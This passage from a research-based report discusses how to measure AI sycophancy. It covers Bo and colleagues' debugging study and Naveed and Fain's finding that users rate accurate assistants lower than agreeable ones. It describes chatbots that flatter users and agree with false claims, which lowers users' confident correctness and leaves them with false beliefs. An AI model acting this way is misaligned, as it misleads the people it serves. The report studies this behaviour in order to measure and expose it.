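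Only participants who knew a rule at the start can lose it, so the study needs extra recruits. A researcher needs about 138 such participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 65% to 80%. If half of the recruits know the slash rule, that means recruiting about 276 people per group.

Bo and colleagues' debugging study is the closest existing model for such a test. Before and after using each chatbot, participants rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Compared with the other chatbot, the sycophantic one did not significantly change how many statements people got right, but it significantly reduced a score that gave more weight to confident answers. Counting correct answers alone would therefore have missed the harm. The study had no later task without the chatbot and did not ask participants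 to divide the blame.

At the end of the study, the researcher must tell participants which advice was wrong. Otherwise some will leave with the false beliefs the study was designed to measure.

### Why ratings cannot replace these measures

Satisfaction and trust ratings are much easier to collect, but the worse assistant can score higher on them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested its answers to factual questions under repeated pressure from a simulated user. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree strongly with the user.

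The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with these versions and a mildly agreeable one, and had another 198 people use them for feedback on emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. Their ratings of that version and the strongly agreeable one did not differ significantly. A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had no reason to avoid the least accurate one.

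Participants had little chance to catch factual errors while discussing opinions or polishing emails. Ratings might follow accuracy more closely when a command visibly fails, although reliability ratings barely differed in Bo and colleagues' study, where participants could see how well their programs performed. One participant there gave the more accurate chatbot a low reliability rating because they still didn't believe its correct claim that the program had a certain problem.
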